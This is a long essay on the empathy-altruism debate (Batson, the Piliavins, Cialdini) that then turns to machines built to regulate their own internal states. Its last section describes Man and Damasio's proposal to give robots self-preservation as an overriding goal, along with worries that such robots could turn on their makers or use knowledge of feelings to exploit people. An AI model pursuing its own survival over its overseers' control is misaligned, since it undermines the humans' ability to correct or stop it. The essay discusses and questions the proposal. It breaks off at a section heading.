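# Helping others to relieve one's own distress: the empathy-altruism experiments and machines built to regulate themselves

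## What counts as helping someone for their own sake

Psychologists and philosophers agree that people help one another, often at some sacrifice, but they have long disagreed about why. The question is whether helpers sometimes want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake, or always want something that helping brings them, such as praise, a clear conscience or relief from the unpleasantness of watching someone suffer. Since 1981, C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his critics have run experiments to find out. People who build machines that regulate their own internal states have recently run into the same question.

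A man waiting for a train sees a woman he does not know crying on the next bench. The sight upsets him, and he cannot go back to his newspaper. After a minute he walks over, asks what has happened and helps her phone her sister. She calms down, and so does he.

The story fits two accounts of why he comforted her, and his behavior would look the same under either. He may have wanted her to be all right, in which case his own relief came along with hers. Or he may have wanted to stop feeling awful, and comforting her was the way to do it. Darwin described the second motive in *The Descent of Man*, writing that we are "impelled to relieve the sufferings of another" so that our own painful feelings may ease too. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review of research on rodents and small children, repeats the line.

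Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) compares inferring a helper's motive from a single act to solving one equation with two unknowns, since the aim could be the other person's benefit or the helper's own. Asking the helper would not settle it, because in their view people can be wrong about their own motives in either direction. It does help to watch the same person when circumstances change so that the same behavior no longer serves both aims. They imagine an office worker, Frank, who has money, and his colleague Suzie, who loves music. One morning she is unusually attentive to him, and he wonders whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to the weekend's concert. At lunchtime she finds two tickets in her mail, a present from her father, and walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Frank can now conclude that she was after the concert. By 1991 psychologists had run more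 than 20 experiments on helping that follow this plan.

### Ultimate and instrumental goals

An ultimate goal is one an agent seeks for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one the agent seeks only because it leads to something else the agent wants. Doris, Stich and colleagues give an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025). Someone wants an espresso and believes that the best espresso is at the bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go to Main Street. She wants to go there only because she wants the coffee. Such chains of desires have to end in a desire that doesn't depend on any other, or they would run in a circle or go on forever.

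Batson and Shaw argue that the distinction is testable because people behave differently towards the two kinds of goal. If an instrumental goal is blocked, an agent looks for another route to the ultimate goal, and if the ultimate goal is reached by other means, the agent loses interest in the instrumental one. An ultimate goal can't be bypassed in this way. If the man on the platform wanted his own relief, a train that carried him out of earshot would have served him about as well as her recovery did, provided he could put her out of his mind. If he wanted her to be well, leaving on the train would not have achieved his goal.

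Egoistic motivation has one's own welfare, including relief from one's own bad feelings, as its ultimate goal. Altruistic motivation, or genuine concern in everyday terms, has another's welfare as its ultimate goal. Psychological egoism is the doctrine that all ultimate goals are egoistic. Its defenders can accept that people want others to be happy, as Feinberg (1978) made clear in *Psychological Egoism*, but they hold that people want this only as a means to their own welfare.

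Psychological egoism is a universal claim, so one real exception would refute it. But Joshua May points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* that refuting it would not show that altruism exists, because some ultimate goals may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral and arranges it in his will. Batson and Shaw mention a more ordinary case, in which a person helps the victim of an injustice but her ultimate goal is to uphold a principle of justice, not to benefit the victim.

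People can also have more than one motive at a time. Kraut (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, describes a driver who slows down where children are playing, both because she does not want to hurt them and because she does not want to be charged with reckless driving. Her act has an altruistic motive and an egoistic one, though no single motive can be both. The man on the platform may likewise have wanted the woman to feel better and wanted some peace for himself. Batson therefore has to show only that people sometimes want someone else's welfare as an end in itself, not that they are free of self-interest.

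Biologists use "altruism" differently, to mean behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) while raising another's. Even a creature with no mind can be altruistic in this sense.

### What sacrifice and pleasure leave open

Self-sacrifice does not prove that someone helped for another person's sake, because the question is what the helper intended, not how the act turned out. Batson and Shaw do not accept as proof the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He may have acted to escape the guilt of letting them die, to be admired by those left behind, or to be rewarded in the next life. He may also have misjudged the danger. Some of these rewards, such as admiration, even grow with the size of the sacrifice.

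Altruism also does not require sacrifice. Someone who comforts a friend with a hug gives up nothing and may be acting purely for the friend's good. Kraut gives the example of a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He loses nothing by calling, and his motive may be as altruistic as any.

Egoists tend to point to the pleasure or relief that follows a good deed. In a famous story that parallels the railway platform case, Abraham Lincoln argues that everyone is self-interested at bottom, then breaks off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought this refuted him. Lincoln replied, as May tells it, that he would have had "no peace of mind all day" if he had left the old sow worrying, and that he did it for the peace of mind.

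Batson and Shaw answer by distinguishing the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure from the claim that pleasure is always the goal. If reaching any goal brings pleasure, then so does reaching the goal of another's welfare, and the pleasure may be only a consequence. Hauptli, in a supplement on Feinberg's essay, repeats an example from William James: an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but it does not follow that burning coal is the purpose of the voyage. This reply refutes one argument for egoism but does not show that egoism is false, so Lincoln may still have been right about himself.

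Relief is also a harder case than pleasure, because the discomfort comes before the act of helping, while the pleasure comes after it. The man on the platform was already upset when he got up from his bench, and his distress may well be why he got up.

### Concern, distress and knowing how someone feels

Psychologists distinguish two feelings that people can have when they see someone in need. Empathic concern is feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness for the person. Personal distress is feeling upset, anxious or alarmed oneself. To measure these feelings, researchers show participants someone in trouble, or tell them about someone who is, and ask how strongly each adjective on a list fits what they feel. *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors* (Fabi, Weber and Leuthold, 2019) gives the usual lists.

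| Feeling | Adjectives on the rating scale |
|---|---|
| Empathic concern | warm, tender, moved, compassionate, sympathetic, soft-hearted |
| Personal distress | alarmed, upset, worried, disturbed, distressed, troubled, perturbed, grieved |

The sorting is not perfect. A person can be worried or grieved on someone else's behalf, and both words sit on the distress list.

A separate questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, measures how prone people generally are to empathic concern and personal distress. *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* includes one of its items for empathic concern, "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen." An item for personal distress describes going "to pieces" on seeing someone who badly needs help.

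Some evidence suggests that empathic concern and personal distress are distinct. Fabi and colleagues showed 58 students in Tübingen pictures of strangers, with short descriptions of what had happened to them. The students felt more empathic concern for a stranger whose mother had just died and more personal distress over one with severe chest pain. Their questionnaire scores for general proneness to each feeling did not significantly predict what they felt.

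Empathic concern and personal distress also go with different attitudes to helping. Takaishi, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological barriers to bystander AED use*, asked 1,050 Japanese adults to imagine a stranger collapsing in front of them on a station platform with nobody else around. Higher empathic concern went with roughly double the odds of being willing to use a defibrillator, and higher personal distress with odds about a third lower, after allowing for age, sex and training. People may behave differently in a real emergency, but these opposite associations suggest that the two feelings are distinct.

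Personal distress and empathic concern are emotions rather than motives, and the claim that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation is disputed. Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade defended it in *Distress and empathy* (1987). They argued that personal distress seems to move people to reduce their own unpleasant arousal, much as the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of behaviour as tension reduction would predict, while empathic concern seems to move them to reduce the other person's need. An egoist can accept every adjective in the table and reply that tender feelings for a sufferer are also painful, and that people who have them want to end their own pain.

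Knowing how someone feels is different from both caring about them and being distressed by their suffering. In an online exchange with Batson that followed the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the primatologist Frans de Waal cited the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who understood what people wanted and used that knowledge to exploit them. Batson added that a skilled chess player or negotiator puts himself in his opponent's shoes to beat him. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models of the day averaged 81% on five such tests, where people had averaged 56%. A high score on these tests is evidence of knowledge about emotions, which can also be used to exploit people.

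Batson and de Waal disagreed about whether concern requires sharing the other's feeling. De Waal thinks concern grows out of an automatic resonance in which the other's situation becomes partly one's own, so the line between self and other matters less than Batson supposes. Batson objected that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who may feel nothing.

### Hunger and the set point

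Hunger is the clearest example of the tension reduction Hull had in mind. The body keeps certain internal quantities within narrow limits, and the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for this process in 1929, according to *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior*. A homeostatic variable is an internal quantity, such as energy or temperature, that an organism or machine acts to keep near a target value, called its set point. A drive is a number, zero or above, that measures how far the variables are from their set points. In the hours after a meal, energy falls and the drive rises. The animal looks for food and eats, and the drive falls again.

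Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a theory in which the reward from a meal is the amount by which it lowers the drive. The same sandwich is therefore more rewarding to someone who has not eaten since yesterday. An animal that learns from such rewards also learns to act before the gap opens.

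Real bodies are more complicated than this. The evidence in *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* suggests that long-term overfeeding can raise the set point for body weight. The brain also represents the gap and the push to act separately. In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) recorded from hungry mice and found that the activity of one group of neurons followed the need for food, while that of another followed the motivation to get it. The need signal began to drop when a mouse set off towards the food, before it had eaten.

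Kraut reconstructs an argument for egoism from ideas in Plato's dialogues. According to this argument, a hungry person wants food for the satisfaction it brings, and all desires are like hunger, so someone who wants a friend to be happy really wants the satisfaction of seeing it. Kraut answers with the example of a parent who arranges for their children to prosper long after the parent's death. The parent wants this despite never getting to feel the satisfaction, so some desires are unlike hunger. The example does not help with the case of the man on the platform, who felt relief within minutes.

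An engineer can build the hunger scheme into a machine by giving a simulated animal an energy level that falls a little at every step, and rewarding the program only for closing the gap between that level and a fixed target. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents of this kind, taking human personal distress as their starting point. The engineer can then bring in a partner in two ways. The agent can read the partner's energy level as information, which corresponds to knowing how someone feels. Or the engineer can couple the two by making the partner's drive part of the agent's own, with a weight that sets how much it counts. With coupling, a well-fed agent with a starving partner has a high drive, which it can lower by giving food away.

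In Sanyal's (2026) *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, the planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, and there is no reward for the partner's welfare. Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy or is altruistic. Batson and Shaw might have refused to discuss its motives, since they thought that having goals generally takes a brain like a higher mammal's. But an engineer can check an agent's behaviour for two of their signs of a goal, which are whether it tries other routes when something blocks the direct one and whether it stops trying once it reaches the goal.

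The coupled machine is a simplified version of the man on the platform. The woman's crying pushed him away from his set point, and helping her brought him back. Both help because another's need disturbs their own balance, so it is unclear whether they are after the other's welfare or their own.

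## Batson's case that empathic concern aims at the other person's welfare

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern for someone in need produces altruistic motivation. Batson and Shaw add that the more concern a person feels, the stronger this motivation becomes. If the man on the platform was mostly anxious and upset when he saw the woman crying, Batson would expect him to be trying to relieve his own distress. If he also felt sympathy and tenderness for her, Batson thinks he had a further motive, whose ultimate goal was her welfare.

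In 1991 they called the feeling "empathy", a word psychologists also use for understanding someone's point of view and for catching someone's mood. Batson later preferred "empathic concern". *A Scientific Search for Altruism* defines it as an emotion directed at the other person that arises from how that person seems to be faring and is congruent with it. "Congruent" roughly means that the feeling is sorrowful when the other person is doing badly. Besides the unconscious accident victim, Batson gave another example of concern without a shared feeling in the National Humanities Center exchange. The psychologist Paul van Lange had suggested that a child watching *Bambi* shares the deer's feelings. Batson guessed that the child would be frightened even if Bambi hadn't noticed the predator stalking him. The child can't have caught that fear from the deer, so Batson counts it as fear for Bambi.

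The idea that sympathy moves people to help for the sufferer's sake goes back at least to Aquinas. Batson added a model detailed enough to yield falsifiable predictions.

### Three paths from need to help

Batson and Shaw's model describes three paths, two of them egoistic, by which seeing someone in need can lead to helping. On each path, a person perceives the need, has an inner response, forms a motive and weighs the drawbacks before acting.

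On the reward-and-punishment path, the person expects a reward for helping or a punishment for not helping, and his motive is to gain the reward or avoid the punishment. The man on the platform might look forward to the woman's thanks, or worry about what the other passengers will think if he keeps reading his newspaper. He learned these expectations from what happened to him and to others in similar situations. The rewards and punishments can also be private, such as thinking well of himself or feeling guilty.

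The distress path does not depend on such expectations, because seeing the need is enough to cause personal distress, which Batson and Shaw call aversive arousal, and the person is motivated to get rid of it. The two egoistic motives often occur together, but not always. Someone who makes a routine yearly donation to charity may think about the rewards of giving and feel hardly any distress, while someone who comes upon a gory car accident may feel a great deal of distress and give no thought to rewards. The two motives can also conflict. A person who comforts a badly injured accident victim may earn praise for it, but has to stay close to what is upsetting.

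The empathy path also starts with perceiving another person's need, but the perception arouses empathic concern, and the motive is to have that need reduced. Batson and Shaw do not expect this motive to occur alone, because the conditions that arouse concern are also likely to arouse distress and thoughts of reward. When the motives' goals are compatible, their strengths should add up, so a concerned person who helps will usually have several motives.

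On every path, the person then weighs the benefits of each possible act against its costs, which include pain, time, money and effort. The stronger the motive, the greater the benefit of satisfying it. Batson and Shaw accept that wanting to limit one's own costs is egoistic, but they treat it as a second motive that exists alongside the altruistic one and does not change it. A father who buys his feverish daughter's medicine at the nearest pharmacy to save himself time still wants her to get well just as much.

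The paths differ in which acts lead to the goal.

| Ultimate goal | Helping | Someone else helps | A good excuse for not helping | Leaving | Is a failed attempt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a reward | Works | No use | No use | No use | Often |
| Avoid a punishment | Works | Works | Works | No use | Often |
| End one's own arousal | Works | Works | No use | Works | No |
| Relieve the other's need | Works | Works | No use | No use | No |

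A man who wants to end his own distress at a woman's need and a man who wants her to be all right can both get what they want if she is helped successfully, whether by them or by someone else. They differ only in that leaving can satisfy the first man but not the second. Leaving is the simplest kind of exit, an act that ends one's own distress at another's need without changing that need. Batson and his colleagues therefore built their best-known experiments around exits.

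Help from someone else can satisfy concern but not the wish for a reward. If the woman's sister steps off the next train and comforts her, the concerned man has everything he wanted, but a man who was hoping for thanks has lost his chance to earn them. Batson and Shaw say that effective help from another person should serve the concerned man's goal as well as his own help would, but no better.

A person who feels concern may still do nothing if helping demands too much, and the motive then slowly fades. Batson and Shaw also mention quicker ways to be rid of it. The man could persuade himself that the woman is not really in trouble, or think less of her, or stop considering things from her side. Each of these removes the concern, and the motivation with it, without achieving the altruistic goal. In *Altruism: Myth or Reality?*, an article for the online magazine In-Mind, Batson and his colleagues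 suggest that nurses of terminal patients and pedestrians who pass homeless people may try not to feel concern, because they know what it would move them to do. They call this an egoistic motive to avoid altruistic motivation. An egoist could describe the same pedestrian as someone avoiding an unpleasant feeling, so this kind of avoidance does not support either side.

### Where concern comes from

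Batson and Shaw traced empathic concern to taking the perspective of the person in need, which means imagining how the situation affects that person. Paying attention is not enough, since one can watch someone's troubles closely without feeling concern. Remembering a similar trouble of one's own can help, but it can also get in the way if people become so absorbed in their memories that they stop thinking about the other person. Batson and Shaw quote Adam Smith's example of condoling with a man who has lost his only son. Smith imagines being the bereaved father rather than losing a son of his own, so his grief is "entirely upon your account, and not in the least upon my own."

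People take another's perspective because somebody tells them to, because they have been through something similar, or because they are attached to the person. Batson and Shaw admit they cannot define attachment and offer only clues to it, such as heartache at separation and joy at reunion. Their model case is a parent's attachment to a child. Attachment makes people more likely to take the other's perspective and, once they have, strengthens their concern. Concern is also stronger when the need is greater. But someone who perceives no need, or never takes the other's perspective, should feel no empathic concern, however close the relationship.

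Batson later revised this account. In *An additional antecedent of empathic concern*, Batson, Eklund and colleagues found that valuing a person's welfare increases concern independently of taking that person's perspective. In his 2009 essay for the National Humanities Center, Batson wrote that concern in everyday life comes from perceiving that someone is in need and from valuing that person's welfare intrinsically. He denied that people must see the other as similar to themselves to feel concern. He also proposed that concern for strangers evolved from parental care, which humans can extend to other people's children and even to pets.

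The revision makes valuing a stranger's welfare for its own sake an ingredient of concern. This is very close to what egoists say nobody does, so they are unlikely to accept it, and the case for altruism has to rest on how concerned people behave.

Batson also questions the common view that concern develops out of personal distress. He suggests that the two feelings may have separate origins, both in evolution and in childhood. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, a developmental psychologist who took part in the exchange, saw more continuity between them. Babies cry when they hear others in distress, and during the first two years this reflex gradually gives way to more controlled concern and caring acts. She thinks traces of the early reaction remain and still push adults to help. Batson replied that it remains to be seen whether his own view is right.

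### An unpleasant feeling with another aim

Batson and Shaw write that empathic concern is likely to be unpleasant, though people may be glad they are capable of it. They grant that a concerned person who helps will probably feel better afterwards, but they consider this relief, like the pleasure of reaching any goal, a consequence rather than the aim.

On Batson's view, personal distress motivates people to relieve their own discomfort, while empathic concern motivates them to help the other person. The difference is like that between two people responding to a smoke alarm. Someone who only wants quiet can take out the battery, but someone worried about the kitchen turns off the stove and welcomes the quiet as a side effect. The unpleasant noise gets both people to act, so discomfort can prompt an action even when relieving it isn't the goal.

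An egoist can still reply that everybody who gets up only wants quiet.

### How to tell the goals apart

Batson's method for identifying a person's ultimate goal has two steps. The researcher lists the goals the person might plausibly have, then changes the circumstances so that the person can reach one of them without the others. The person should then act in whichever way serves their ultimate goal.

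Frank's lunchtime discovery about Suzie follows this pattern. He could learn something from her concert tickets only because he already suspected she might want the concert more than his company. Batson and Shaw point out that people reason this way all the time, for instance when they watch whether a student stays interested in a subject after receiving a grade.

Suppose instead that Suzie had come back with the tickets and still invited Frank. He could have ruled out the concert as her goal, but he could not have concluded that she liked him, because she might have wanted a loan. A test like this can rule out only the goal that it separates from the others.

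To apply the method to helping, researchers start from a finding that both sides accept: people who feel more empathic concern for someone are more likely to help. They then give some participants an easier way to get a particular benefit for themselves. The benefit was the ultimate goal if the link between concern and helping disappears among those participants, but not if the link survives. The table above lists the main tests. An easy chance to leave tests whether people help to reduce their own arousal, a good excuse for not helping tests whether they help to avoid punishment, and rescue by someone else tests whether they help for the rewards of being the helper.

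The inference fails if participants do not believe that the easier route leads to the benefit. If the man on the platform expects to keep picturing the woman's face all the way home, he will not expect boarding his train to bring him relief, so either motive could explain his decision to stay. Much of the later argument between Batson and his critics is about what participants expected to feel.

Nobody can be sure, also, that the list of possible goals is complete, which Batson calls the "open set" problem. His conclusions therefore have to be provisional, although he thinks that new plausible alternatives become less likely as the evidence grows and becomes more varied. Batson and Shaw were more confident when they compared their reasoning to that of Sherlock Holmes, who accepts whatever remains after he has eliminated the impossible. That method requires a complete list of possible explanations.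 But they too accepted the hypothesis only tentatively, pending new evidence or a plausible new egoistic explanation.

Batson and Shaw think one clear case of altruism would matter a good deal because it would remove egoism's advantage of simplicity. As long as self-benefit can explain every act of helping, we don't need to suppose a second kind of motive. Once some acts require one, simplicity is no longer a reason to read the doubtful cases as selfish. They mention a mother who runs across a playground to a child with a skinned knee. Her motive might be egoistic, altruistic, both or neither, and even with proof of altruism elsewhere, we still would not know which.

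### What Batson does not claim

Batson's hypothesis covers only empathic concern and the motive it produces. In the online exchange, Batson (2009) wrote that much helping is clearly not altruistic, and that this possibility deserves consideration in every case of helping. He does not claim that empathic concern is the only source of altruism, though he thought it less clear whether other sources exist. An act that someone performs by reflex, with no goal, is neither altruistic nor egoistic on his definitions, however much good it does.

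Batson does not think that empathic concern makes people selfless. Van Lange cited evidence that it adds a wish to benefit the other person without weakening the wish to benefit oneself, and Batson agreed. An altruistic motive can also be so weak that a mild dislike of being late for work outweighs it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts that people who feel concern should be more likely to help, but some of them will have stronger conflicting desires.

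Altruistic motivation can also be morally bad, because it is directed at the person one feels for when other people may have a better claim. A teacher who feels sorry for one pupil may give him a higher mark than he earned, which is unfair to the rest of the class. Batson says that he and his colleagues have found people breaking their own moral standards in this way. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, extend the point to social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by holding back but all do better if everyone contributes. They write that in some circumstances altruism arising from empathic concern threatens the common good more than self-interest does.

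## The case that helpers are relieving their own distress

Bernard Mandeville, a social philosopher in eighteenth-century Britain, thought nobody deserved credit for saving a baby about to drop into a fire because, although the baby benefits, the rescuers act for their own sake. Watching it fall without trying to stop it, he wrote, "would have caused a pain, which self-preservation compelled us to prevent."

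Mandeville's rescuers may be sincerely horrified for the baby and act without a thought of reward. He called pity the gentlest of the passions but still a weakness, like anger or fear, and noted that it had corrupted judges, much as sympathy for one pupil biases a teacher's marking in Batson's work. He argued that even people who do good in secret and want no thanks enjoy contemplating their own worth.

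The pain in his remark about the baby could come from seeing the baby fall or from having done nothing about it. Turning away would spare a person the sight but not the guilt, and they may feel worse for it. Batson and Shaw quoted the passage as an example of avoiding guilt and shame, while a later In-Mind article by Batson and colleagues treats it as an example of escaping distress. Modern egoists have turned both readings into theories and added others.

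### One kind of motive for everything

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a gift is a voluntary act and that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good," so nobody gives without expecting some good for himself. The argument is valid, but its second premise assumes the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, egoism nevertheless became the prevailing view of human motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. Santa Clara University's *Unmasking the Motives of the Good Samaritan* describes it as the long-dominant view in psychology.

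The view that helpers are relieving their own distress is attractive partly because it is simple. A single principle, that people act to end what feels bad and to get what feels good, explains why they pull their hands away from hot pans, eat when they are hungry and shut the window on a noisy street. Hedonism, a version of egoism, is the claim that ending what feels bad and getting what feels good are our only ultimate desires. To explain helping, a hedonist has to add only that other people's suffering feels bad to us, which everyone in the debate accepts.

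Batson and Shaw concede that the egoist's two principles, reward learning and arousal reduction, are classic approaches to motivation, that each gives fairly precise predictions about helping, and that a large body of research supports each. They object that the two together do not explain everything.

If all motives are selfish, a government that wants citizens to help one another has to give them selfish reasons to do it. John Stuart Mill, who was both a utilitarian and an egoist, accepted this and proposed social pressures that would make it in people's own interest to act for the general good.

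### Ending an unpleasant arousal

Jane and Irving Piliavin and their colleagues worked out the distress theory in most detail, mainly to explain what bystanders do in emergencies. In their account, when someone sees a stranger collapse, his heart speeds up and his muscles tense. This arousal can be pleasant, as it is on a roller coaster, but it becomes distress when the bystander attributes it to the stranger's trouble. A man who attributes his racing heart to coffee has no such distress to relieve by helping the woman crying on the next bench.

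Arousal tends to be stronger when the emergency is serious and unmistakable, when the bystander is near, and when he feels close to the victim. The stronger the arousal, the more he wants to be rid of it.

Martin Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, gave association as one reason that one person's trouble can disturb another person's body. A child who has cut her own finger winces when she sees another child bleeding, because the sight brings back the pain. Hoffman called the result empathic distress, and in 1981 he wrote that it is unpleasant and that "helping the victim is usually the best way to get rid of the source." That sentence sums up well the theory that people help to relieve their own distress, though Hoffman himself thought that altruism was part of human nature. The word "usually" is important because it allows that something other than helping may sometimes be a better way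 to end the distress.

The theory implies that people will do something else when helping is not the best way to relieve their distress. EBSCO's *Helping behavior theories*, a short encyclopedia article, calls the Piliavins' theory the arousal cost-reward model and says that people often choose the response with the least net personal cost. Not helping has costs too, such as blame from onlookers and continued distress. If helping has a low cost and ignoring the victim has a high one, the bystander steps in. If helping is dangerous but the victim is hard to ignore, he may shout for someone else or persuade himself that the situation is not so bad. If helping is costly and nobody will blame him, he leaves. The Piliavins made an exception for the most sudden and clear-cut emergencies, in which people sometimes rush in without weighing the costs.

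Suppose that being entirely free of his distress is worth 10 units to the man on the platform. Comforting the woman would end the distress, but the awkwardness and perhaps a missed train would take away 4 units, leaving him 6 ahead. Walking to the far end of the platform would also end it and take away only 1, leaving him 9 ahead, so he walks. If the platform is so crowded that pushing through takes away 7, walking leaves him only 3 ahead, so he comforts her instead.

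If he is twice as upset, relief is worth 20 to him. With a clear platform he gains 16 by helping and 19 by walking away, so he still walks away. Stronger feeling raises the value of both options by the same amount and does not change which one leaves him better off. Batson and Shaw therefore take the theory to predict that an easy exit will reduce helping at least as much among people who feel a lot of empathy as among people who feel little.

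That prediction assumes that leaving ends all of the man's distress. Suppose it ends only four-fifths, because he will go on thinking about her. When full relief is worth 10 to him, leaving brings a net gain of 7 and helping brings 6, so he leaves. When it is worth 20, leaving brings 15 and helping brings 16, so he helps. He is entirely selfish, yet he leaves when he is mildly upset and helps when he is very upset, as an altruist might.

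### Lifting a low mood

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, thought the important feeling was sadness. He and his colleagues developed the negative-state relief theory in the 1970s to explain why sad people are sometimes more helpful. According to EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy*, the theory is that people learn to associate good deeds with personal satisfaction, and so do them to cheer themselves up. A child gets thanks and praise for sharing her sweets, and in time she feels pleased with herself for sharing even when nobody is watching. As an adult, she can cheer herself up on a bad day by doing someone a favor.

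In 1987 Cialdini, Mark Schaller and others applied this to empathy. They argued that feeling for a person who is suffering makes people temporarily sad, and that sad people help because helping "can be used instrumentally to restore mood." If so, empathic people help more simply because they are sadder.

Batson and Shaw distinguish Cialdini's explanation from a simpler theory, in which people learn that helping someone they feel for earns them extra praise or pride. In Cialdini's explanation, the reward is the same with or without empathy, but empathy makes people need it more, just as a sandwich is worth more to someone who is hungry.

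Cialdini's theory makes several predictions. The source of the sadness should not matter, so a woman whose holiday has just been cancelled should be more willing to help a stranger with an unrelated problem. Small children, who have not yet learned that good deeds feel good, should not become more helpful when they are sad. Unpleasant kinds of help should appeal less to a sad person, because they are a poor way to cheer up. Anything else that lifts a sad person's mood should work as well as helping. If the man on the platform gets a call offering him a job he badly wanted, he should feel less need to comfort the woman, although she is still crying a few feet away. Cialdini's group and Batson's both tested this last prediction, and they disagreed about the results.

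The Piliavins' bystander wants the distressing sight to stop, and he can either help or leave. Cialdini's sad helper wants to be in a better mood, and leaving doesn't improve it. A man who boards his train and leaves a crying woman behind no longer hears her, but he may feel low all the way home. So Cialdini can accept that people who feel empathy keep helping even when they could easily leave. That result is strong evidence against the Piliavins' account of empathy but hardly any against Cialdini's.

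The two theories also differ on whether the help has to succeed. The distressed bystander needs the woman to stop crying, but the sad helper may need only to feel that he has done a good deed, and a kind attempt is often enough for that.

### Guilt, shared joy and combinations of motives

Researchers have proposed other egoistic motives for helping besides relieving distress and sadness. Some egoists hold that people have learned to feel an extra obligation towards anyone they feel sorry for, and that they help to escape the disapproval or guilt that would follow if they did nothing. Others hold that the helper looks forward to sharing the victim's joy when the trouble is over. The helper can share that joy whether the rescue comes from the helper, another person or luck, but only after learning that things turned out well. On this view, a person who expects never to hear the outcome should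 have no special reason to help. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list escape from arousal, disapproval, guilt, shame and sadness, along with the wish for shared joy, as the egoistic motives that researchers had tested. They propose instead that people help those in whom they see part of themselves.

These motives can work together, which makes egoism harder to refute than any one of the theories. The man on the platform may be upset by the crying, sad for the woman and worried that he will feel guilty tonight. Leaving on a train would relieve the first of these feelings and perhaps none of the others. If he stays to help, that counts against the distress theory but not against egoism as a whole. Even if Batson's side blocks each selfish motive in turn, an egoist can say that another one took over, unless an experiment blocks several at once.

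An egoist who can always name another selfish motive after the fact is not predicting anything. The theories of the Piliavins and Cialdini deserve attention because each predicts when a concerned person will stop helping.

### What each theory predicts

The table shows what each theory predicts for someone who feels strong empathic concern. Batson and the Piliavins both predict that people who are mostly anxious and upset will help less when they can easily leave, so testing such people can't distinguish the two theories.

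Cialdini's theory does not clearly predict how a person will react when someone else solves the problem. If the woman's sister arrives and comforts her, the man misses the satisfaction of having helped, but the happy ending may cheer him up anyway. If it doesn't, he is still sad and might look for another good deed to do. If he is disappointed because he wanted to comfort her himself, his motive is hard to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich and colleagues think that a wish to relieve a friend's suffering oneself does not fit neatly into either the egoistic or the altruistic category.

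Batson's prediction differs from the Piliavins' when people are allowed to leave and from Cialdini's when they are cheered up, but no single column separates it from both.

| Theory and ultimate goal | The helper can easily leave | Something else cheers the helper up | Someone else solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversive-arousal reduction: end one's own distress | Helps less, if leaving really ends the distress | Still helps, because the upsetting sight remains | Satisfied |
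| Negative-state relief: lift one's own mood | Still helps, because leaving does not lift the mood | Helps less | Satisfied only if the news lifts the mood |
| Empathy-altruism: relieve the other's need | Still helps | Still helps | Satisfied |

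## The case for building concern out of a machine's self-regulation

Mandeville cited rescuers' distress to argue that they deserved no credit. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, and several colleagues think engineers should build something like that distress into machines. They propose a machine that has to keep itself in balance, and other people's troubles could upset that balance.

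### A machine with something to lose

Engineers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals these are. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an agent in an unpredictable world needs self-preservation as its own overriding goal. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, and in creatures with minds, feelings express the state of the body. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire something that works like feelings. It could then judge its behavior by whether that behavior helped or harmed it.

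Ross Ashby's homeostat, a device of the 1950s, could already restore its own stability to some extent. Damasio and Kingson Man, who worked at Damasio's institute, wanted a machine whose body could come to harm. Engineers usually make a robot resilient by adding armor or processing power, but in a passage that Nerdist quotes, the two men start by "introducing vulnerability". They had soft materials in mind, such as an electronic skin with droplets of liquid metal in a stretchy base. A tear changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the damage.

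Man and Damasio expected a robot concerned with its own survival to adapt better than a conventional one. A designer can't write a rule for every situation, but such a robot might find its own answers. Its basic goals and values would then be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed," as the Genetic Literacy Project quotes them. They thought the robot might benefit from acting as if it had feelings, even if it never had any, and they did not promise that it would have an inner life like a person's.

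The values a robot discovers by looking after itself may not include anyone else's welfare. Man and Damasio knew the stories about robots turning on their makers, and they thought a feeling robot would be safe as long as it could also know about the feelings of others. According to ScienceAlert, they expected robots to get better at empathy as they got better at feeling in general. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post on their article, repeats their two rules for robots, which are to feel good and to feel empathy.

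The blogger was uneasy about this. He had not worried much about AI because machines have no survival instinct, and the proposal would give them one. In the comments, he and a reader discussed a robot that maintains a bridge. The reader thought the robot could suffer if its goal was more to stop the feeling it got when the bridge needed repairs than to get the repairs done. Such a robot would repair the bridge for the same reason the Piliavins' bystander helps the victim, to relieve its own distress.

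Man and Damasio's safeguard also asks too little, at least as they worded it in 2019. Bernie Madoff knew about the feelings of others.

### Why reading emotions is not enough

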